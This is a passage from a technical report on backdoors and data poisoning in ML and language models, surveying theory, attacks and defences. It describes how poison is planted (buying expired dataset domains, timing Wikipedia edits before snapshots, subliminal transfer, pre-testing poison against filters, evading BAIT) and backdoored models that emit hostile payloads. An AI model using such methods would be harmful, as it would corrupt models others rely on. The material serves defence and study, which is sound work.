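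A defender with unlimited computing power can label a random sample of inputs with the function it received, learn a new function from those labels, and use the new function to predict the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the original function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. The samples have to be small enough that they rarely include an altered answer, but large enough to learn from.

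Whether both are possible depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The best success rate a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The constants in the proof put the error at no more than about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and one altered answer in a million, that is 1.5%. For neural networks, $d$ grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in a billion.

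A rarer trigger makes this defender's task easier, although it makes random testing before release harder. The defender already has the suspicious input, and because a rarer trigger alters fewer other answers, fewer of the defender's samples are corrupted.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They also proved that, if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether its answer to one input has changed.

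Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. To change the answer for only a few inputs, an attacker needs a long path that few inputs follow. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million follows a given path of 20 questions. The defender can therefore check the length of an input's path, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

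The main restriction on the positive results is that the trigger must be random. Christiano and colleagues explain that if attackers could choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. The bank's contractor chose the street name used as the trigger, so these results don't directly protect the bank.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any backdoor without knowing whether there is one to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

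Their starting point is a way to correct a faulty calculator. Suppose a program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of additions and subtractions. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

This takes three operations, and all three are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. That answer is almost certain to be right, but the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

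The same idea works on a model if the correct answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the customer's input, runs the model on them and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the customer's answer. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. This avoids using the model's own answer to the customer's input, which the attacker may have corrupted. To corrupt the answers at the random points too, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

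For linear functions, this needs no new labelled data or access to the weights, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features. But it can magnify the model's ordinary errors. Under the basic guarantee, these errors can grow by a factor of up to $20n$ for $n$ features, or 1,000 for 50 features. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees.

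The method assumes that the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control, have a certain structure. Its only assumption about the suspect model is a level of accuracy that the defender can test. Loan decisions might come close to having this structure. In *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from the same MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) list as an open question whether natural language has any usable structure of this kind. Until someone finds one, the method can't clean the bank's chat assistant.

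### Why poisoned labels can't hide a trigger rule

In the signature construction, the attacker edits the model directly, but a contractor can only supply examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker limited to supplying examples could plant a trigger rule that a defender with the weights could not feasibly reconstruct.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ satisfies the trigger rule and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a training set $S$ in which inputs with $V(x) = 1$ have the payload as their answer and the others have ordinary answers. Kaneko's proof requires that the rule affect training only through the answers in $S$, so the model's architecture, starting weights, settings and random draws must not depend on the rule. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker later uses with the backdoor.

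Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ produces the payload on $x$, and define

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

To compute $h_S$, one trains a model on $S$, gives it $x$ and checks for the payload. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and goes off on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Kaneko's lemma is that $h_S$ is an efficient learner for $V$, with

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

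The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The procedure receives no information about $V$ except labelled examples, runs in a reasonable time, and produces something that agrees with $V$ on nearly all new inputs, so by definition it learns $V$. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of $V$.

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model only if the trigger rule is learnable, and in that case a defender can learn the rule too. Suppose the contractor needed 250 questions that mention the street and 250 that don't. With 500 labelled questions from the same source, the bank could train a model that recognises the trigger about as reliably as its assistant does. This model would be another neural network, so it wouldn't give the bank a written description of the trigger.

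A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If the attacker wants it in the weights, it has to get there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the prediction on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret number for its position, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

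The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same amount of labelled data to classify whether a list was a trigger. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Easy rule, backdoored model | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, backdoored model on its training lists | Hard rule, backdoored model on new lists | Hard rule, defender |
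|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 85 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 82 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 82 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 87 | 51 | 50 |

Both rules were secret, but only the easy one produced a working backdoor, and the defender rebuilt it. With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, too few to be secure by cryptographic standards, so this experiment shows the limits of ordinary fine-tuning, not of every possible algorithm.

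In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, using sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step. The defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up.

Kaneko also replaced the true labels with labels a defender could get from the backdoored model. An existing trigger-search method proposed likely inputs, and the model's response to each input served as its label. This worked as well as the true labels for one or two strings and took about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples.

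A third experiment used published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style or BITE's collection of natural words. For these triggers, in that order, the backdoored models averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defenders averaged 84%, 80% and 88%. Such triggers can get past particular filters, but rebuilding them was no harder than planting them.

### What the defender must already have

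Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a bank that doesn't suspect a backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, but one blocked command gives the bank only one example rather than 250.

Kaneko's proof also covers only rebuilding a trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding one input that sets it off, or removing it. A poisoned model could therefore pass every test the bank runs without contradicting the proof.

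The labels are hardest to get when they would be most useful. If the payload is obvious, the defender can recognise a trigger from the suspect model's answer, without training a copy. A copy would help more with a subtle payload, such as the fund recommendation, but then the defender can't tell from a single answer whether the question was a trigger.

### Which results cover someone who can only add data

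The 2022 and 2026 results are compatible because they give the attacker control of different things.

| What the attacker controls | Result | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Queries | Finding a changed answer is as hard as forging a signature |
| The random draws in training | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Telling the models apart is as hard as certain lattice problems |
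| The choice of function, but not the trigger | Christiano and colleagues | The function and one input | Efficient defence is possible for learnable classes, but not for general programs |
| The labels of training examples | Kaneko | Weights and labelled triggered inputs | The defender can rebuild any rule the attacker can plant |

If the contractor tried to copy the loan company's method by signing some customer questions and pairing them with the payload, the model would have to learn to verify signatures from those examples alone. If that were too hard, the model would at best memorise the signed questions, as Kaneko's models did with the hard rule. The loan company avoids this problem by building the signature check into the network.

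Only Kaneko's result covers attackers who can only add data, and it applies only when the trigger rule enters through labels alone. It doesn't cover the declaration-based poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which states the link between trigger and payload in prose. The triggers in that study were simple strings, though, which are easy to learn anyway. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used a route other than labels to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to rebuild.

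The two kinds of attacker also call for different precautions. Alam and Saalmann describe how a trainer could give a customer a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers from an honest party. This would rule out both of the 2022 attacks, but it still requires too much computation for large models. It wouldn't stop the contractor, because running the agreed algorithm on poisoned examples produces a valid proof and a backdoored model.

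## Screening the data before training

Before training starts, the contractor's poisoned examples have not affected the model, and a developer who finds them can delete them. To find them, the developer can check where each example came from and look for signs of poisoning in the example itself.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

When a publisher releases a dataset as a list of web addresses, each developer downloads the content separately, sometimes years later. An attacker can exploit that delay by buying domains that have expired. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked the domains behind ten image datasets and found that many had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For under $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M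 on the day of its release, because domains had already expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the list.

The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

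The second attack Carlini and colleagues describe targets Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a page and edit the page just before. A later correction doesn't change the snapshot. From the timing of past snapshots and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attack well below these figures.

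The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's publisher records the hash of each file when collecting it, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless files, because ordinary changes such as resizing an image also change its hash. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

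Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying the release of each Wikipedia snapshot and first applying corrections from trusted editors. Editors would catch 90% of malicious edits with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets had added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool offered an optional check against them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

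Hashes help only if the attacker can't replace the list of hashes too. A publisher can prevent that by digitally signing each version of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues also propose a public log of versions, so that nobody can secretly give one customer a different list. These measures prove that the data hasn't changed since the publisher collected it. They don't help if the data was already poisoned by then, so the contractor's examples would still carry a valid signature.

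### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for poison in the way a network represents its training examples. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every example with a given label, record the representation $r_i$, the vector of activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation $\bar r$ from each.
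4. Find the top singular direction $v$, along which the resulting vectors vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

The method works because the trigger predicts the label so strongly that the network amplifies the trigger's signal. Tran and colleagues found no usable signal in the raw pixels.

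Suppose that ten examples share a label, two of them are poisoned, and each representation has only two numbers. The average is (2, 0).

| Examples | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | 4 |
| Four clean | (0, −3) | (−2, −3) | 4 |
| Two poisoned | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The squares in the third column add up to 160 for the first number and 72 for the second, so $v$ points along the first. A defender who expects two poisoned examples deletes three, removing both poisoned examples and one clean one.

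If the poisoned examples were at (5, 0) instead, the sums would be 40 and 72, and $v$ would point along the second number. The clean examples would score 9 and the poisoned ones 0, so the defender would delete clean examples and keep every poisoned one.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the clean and poisoned averages, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

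Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, they must be about 4,900 standard deviations apart. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, but the proof provides no practical guarantee at the scale of pretraining.

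The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images for each of ten labels. About 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of images with the trigger. After screening and retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was often within one percentage point of a clean network's.

An attacker can defeat spectral signatures by making poisoned examples resemble normal examples with the same label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) put 100 such images in a set of 800. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned.

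Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, sorts each label's representations into two groups and treats an unusually small or separate group as suspect. Like the spectral method, it depends on a gap between the representations of poisoned and clean examples. Both methods suit labelled data better than chat data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of code one label at a time, so there is less natural variation within each group, but a chat dataset has no labels to group by.

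### Perplexity, loss and duplicates

Simpler filters look for text that is odd, hard to learn or repeated. A perplexity filter, which looks for odd text, often misses fluent poison, as it does at run time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on poisoned training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. Set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of those triggered by meaning. Deleting 5% of the data at random would have removed more of the poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned answers were more natural by this measure than the harmless ones, with an average perplexity of 7.8 compared with 14.1.

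Another filter removes the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicts worst during training. This helps only if the model learns poison more slowly than ordinary data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that trains a model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would. The model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples weren't unusually hard to predict.

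In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, nearly all the poisoned examples had lower loss than the clean ones. A filter that deleted the lowest-loss examples would have caught most of them but done little against the refusal attack. The developer would need to know the attack to choose between deleting low-loss and high-loss examples.

Removing duplicates stops an attacker who plants 250 copies of one document, but not one who has a language model write 250 different versions of it. Deduplication failed on retrieved passages for the same reason.

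### Language models as judges

A language model can read each example and judge its content. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a filter that looks for words unusually common in the dataset. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each method caught and the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Poisoned dataset | Word filter, caught | Word filter, false alarms | Judge, caught | Judge, false alarms |
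|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Hitler's personal details | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show the attacks by Betley and colleagues described earlier, including the inductive backdoor built from lists of food. The judge's perfect scores on them are less impressive because Draganov and colleagues had given it a description of how each attack worked. A developer who doesn't yet suspect an attack can't write that description. Without it, the judge flagged 7.8% of an unpoisoned dataset.

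*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports worse results for defenders without such knowledge. It tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poison that looked like ordinary questions and answers. Most set-ups caught nothing. The best missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms.

Filters can do much better on multimodal data, such as captioned pictures. *TraceGuard* (2026), which examines relationships across the whole dataset, found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets. Three other filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%.

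False alarms matter less here than at run time, because a developer can delete 1% of a billion web pages and hardly notice. The poison that a filter misses matters more. If the filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and the attacker needs $n$ documents to get through, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker must plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, or about 257 if it catches 2.8%. Even 2,500 documents are a tiny part of a web-scale dataset, so a good filter makes the attack more difficult without ruling it out. The extra examples would be harder to plant in a small fine-tuning set. But when Boisvert and colleagues screened their retail agent's training data, the strictest guardrail model missed 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, more than their direct attack had needed to work.

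The formula also assumes that the attacker can't predict what the filter will catch. An attacker with access to the same filter can test each document first and plant only those that pass. A quality filter would be unlikely to flag declaration-based poison, because it is ordinary prose.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Screening is easier once someone has seen the payload, because an influence estimate can measure how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and tested several methods on a prompt that set off the backdoor. Its own method, which traces the answer through the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compare gradients (the changes each example would make to the weights) did poorly because the clean and poisoned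 examples were so similar.

All these methods need a trained model and a prompt that shows the bad behaviour. The bank's blocked download command would provide such a prompt. The developer could then delete the examples responsible and train again, but only after the backdoor had reached a working system.

### Poison that never shows the payload

Influence can also help an attacker hide poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither sequence appeared anywhere in the training data. They wanted this technique, which they call indirect data poisoning, to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data.

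The researchers first computed the gradient that training on the secret itself would produce. They then searched for other text with a similar gradient, by maximising

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that training on the poison changes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the secret would. Searching the data for the secret response would find nothing.

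Researchers pretrained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. For the largest model, they checked how often the tokens of the secret responses were among its most likely predictions. The probability of so many matches in a model that hadn't trained on the data was about $10^{-55}$. Benchmark scores did not change significantly.

This is strong evidence of a hidden association, but the payload was only a few random tokens after a long random prompt. Nobody has shown that the method can plant something like a harmful command. The attacker also has to know the target's tokeniser and train a similar model. The poison was close to gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. Routine cleaning of web data would therefore probably remove this version, even though a search for the payload would not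 find it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded any answer containing anything other than numbers in the right format. They then trained a "student", which started from the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said owls.

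*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the number lists, and that each student trained on 10,000 of those that passed. No word about owls could pass the filter. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link apparently unrelated tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher would have the same links, so learning the numbers would also strengthen its preference for owls. This would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model.

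The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After they trained a LoRA adapter of one size on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate rose to 50.4%. It fell to 12.9% when they tested the model without the system prompt used in training. They saw no effect when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, and concluded that LoRA was the cause.

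Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect, as did more data. Full fine-tuning needed far more lists than a small adapter to produce the effect. This matters to the bank because small adapters are common in the kind of fine-tuning it does.

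Vo and colleagues tested whether the trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. Their first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. That rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% after ten generations. The team picked two of the three starting models because unusually many of those models' number lists passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

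Simple preferences transfer more easily than complicated ones. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed to transfer a whole statement, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans. Number lists are therefore a poor way to plant a backdoor in a coding agent.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data. Their teacher model wrote short answers to everyday requests while following an instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any favourable sentiment towards the target. Unlike most number lists, the remaining answers transferred the preference well across model families. For example, answers written by Gemma 3 changed the preferences of GPT-4.1.

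The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the screened data. Random deletion is the comparison.

| Target | 10% deleted at random | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rates were 36% to 78% after screening with spectral signatures, the same range as after random deletion, and 30% to 64% after activation clustering.

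These tests were harder on the defences than most attacks would be. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. The judge was also the model that had already removed every example it flagged as suspicious. An attacker could prepare data in the same way, but the result doesn't show that a different judge would fail. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in this data, and that people and language models could often recognise these traces by reading the data.

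The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. It is therefore better suited to a supplier who provides most of a dataset than to a contractor who adds a few hundred examples.

### Checking the training run

A clean dataset is no protection if the person running the training secretly uses a different one. An auditor can check for this by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but that can take as much compute as the original run.

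Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose a cheaper check, which they call proof of training steps. After one step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights and declares the data and settings used. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or last few layers, and measures the distance from the trainer's result:

$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

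The threshold $\epsilon$ allows for the small differences between honest runs. If the distance is larger than $\epsilon$, the trainer probably used different data or took extra steps.

In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, checking only the last layer revealed hidden poisoned data in most models when it made up 10% of a batch. For one Llama model, the poisoned share had to reach 50% before this check detected it, though checking a few more layers improved detection. Verifying a training step was up to three times faster than running it.

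At that speed, checking every step would add about a third to the computing cost. Seddik and colleagues note that an auditor can check steps at random instead. If the auditor checks one step in ten and the trainer has poisoned 20, the probability of checking at least one poisoned step is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

at about 3% of the cost of training. This assumes that the trainer has to submit the weights before learning which steps the auditor will check. It also assumes that each poisoned batch contains enough poison to detect. In batches of 16, a single poisoned example is about 6% of the batch, less than the lowest share for which the paper reports detection.

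The auditor also needs the training data, the saved weights and the same hardware as the trainer. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, which usually leaves the checked layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues have not tested it on large models or on pretraining. Neither this method nor the cryptographic proof of training described earlier would reveal the contractor's poison, because the poison is part of the declared dataset.

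## Recovering the trigger from the model

A company that downloads a finished model usually has neither the training data nor any record of the training run. It can still try trigger inversion, which means searching the model for an input that activates a backdoor. Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has triggered examples, and a successful search would supply the first such examples.

### Neural Cleanse

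The early methods were for image classifiers. In a backdoored classifier, a small sticker moves almost any picture to the attacker's label, while moving every picture to some other label takes changes to many more pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for that difference. For each label $t$, they look for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

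The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives label $t$ to every altered picture. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The method then checks whether any label needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 8, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 pixels. The median is 49, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any label whose mask size is more than two of these units below the median. The 8-pixel mask is about 5.5 units below, so its label is suspect, and the mask and its pattern approximate the trigger.

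An alarm doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* points out that backdoors also occur naturally, like the tennis ball in the model trained on unaltered ImageNet.

### Why the search fails on free text

With ten labels, the defender runs ten searches. A chat model's payload can be any sequence of tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), consider a seven-token payload in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible payloads is

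$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

Even a defender who knew the payload would struggle to find the trigger. Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't adjust them gradually as it can pixels. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the payload in order, and one early mistake can make the later tokens wrong too.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and payload together in a Llama 2 model that they had backdoored, running four existing optimisers for 1,000 steps each. The loss kept oscillating, and the search found neither the trigger nor the payload. Across their wider tests, older methods adapted to language models had an average AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

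### BAIT searches for the payload

BAIT searches for the payload without looking for the trigger. Poisoned examples pair many questions with the same payload, so the model learns to follow each payload token with the next, whatever the question. Given the first token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

The defender takes about 20 ordinary prompts, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and appends the same token $a_1$ to each. BAIT then picks the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts:

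$$a_t = \arg\max_v \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(v \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

BAIT repeats this for the following tokens, and runs the whole procedure for every possible first token. If the first token is "Click", a clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about cooking, while a model with a phishing backdoor continues with the same malicious link after both. BAIT flags a model if some sequence keeps a high average probability across all the prompts. Because 20 prompts give only a rough average, it also follows several runner-up tokens at uncertain steps.

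BAIT has to try about 32,000 starting points instead of $10^{31}$ payloads. It requires the output token probabilities but not the weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, three of them closed-source, and report an average AUC of 0.98.

Like ConfGuard, the method was designed for payloads with fixed wording and might miss a fund recommendation phrased differently each time. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* also notes that an attacker can evade BAIT by training the model on ordinary answers that contain parts of the payload, so that one part no longer predicts the next.

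### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, went back to searching for the trigger in February 2026, but they first narrowed the search by making the model reproduce its own poison. A chat model's input contains special tokens that mark where the user's message begins. If the input stops right after those tokens, the model writes a user's message itself, often one resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner has four steps:

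1. Give the model only the tokens that come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs using different decoding settings and random seeds.
2. Group outputs that share short runs of characters, keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and join fragments that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go forward.
3. Cut these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten best.
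4. Generate answers with and without each of the ten candidates, and flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a loss, so the most suspicious candidates $x$ have the lowest values. Averaged over the test prompts $p$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

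The first term uses attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them, so the term measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate. The second is the entropy of the model's output, which drops when a trigger makes the answer almost certain. The third is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls if the candidate makes a different answer more likely.

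Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two kinds of backdoor based on *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that wrote vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, a public platform with thousands of models would get many false alarms. The clean models were also tested only with the score for fixed sentences. One of them came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

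The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. In two Gemma models it found only the first part, and in one Llama model only the end, yet each fragment set off the payload in every test. In one of the coding models, the best candidate was a piece of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. An attacker could make these partial or accidental matches less likely to work by adding near-miss counterexamples to the training data.

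In three of the five missed models with a fixed payload, the scanner picked out a piece of the payload sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never got past the second step.

Half of the examples in the fixed-sentence dataset contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its fine-tuning data would produce the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from the models Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for this task. If only 250 of 100,000 training examples were poisoned, most of the 510 outputs might contain no poison.

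They also say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but that is true only of the first two steps. In the third, they weighted the loss differently for the two kinds of backdoor. In the fourth, they measured how similar the answers were for one kind and ran a vulnerability checker on the code for the other. Someone looking for the bank's fund recommendation would have to come up with another measure.

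### How the scanner compares with BAIT

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025) on their fixed-sentence models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
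| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse in this comparison than in its own paper. It often settled on a sequence that scored higher than the real payload, and then needed a language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. ICLScan worked only when the researchers told it the exact payload. The scanner's designers ran the comparison themselves, on models they had mostly poisoned, so it is better evidence that BAIT's 0.98 doesn't hold in every setting than that their scanner is the best of the three.

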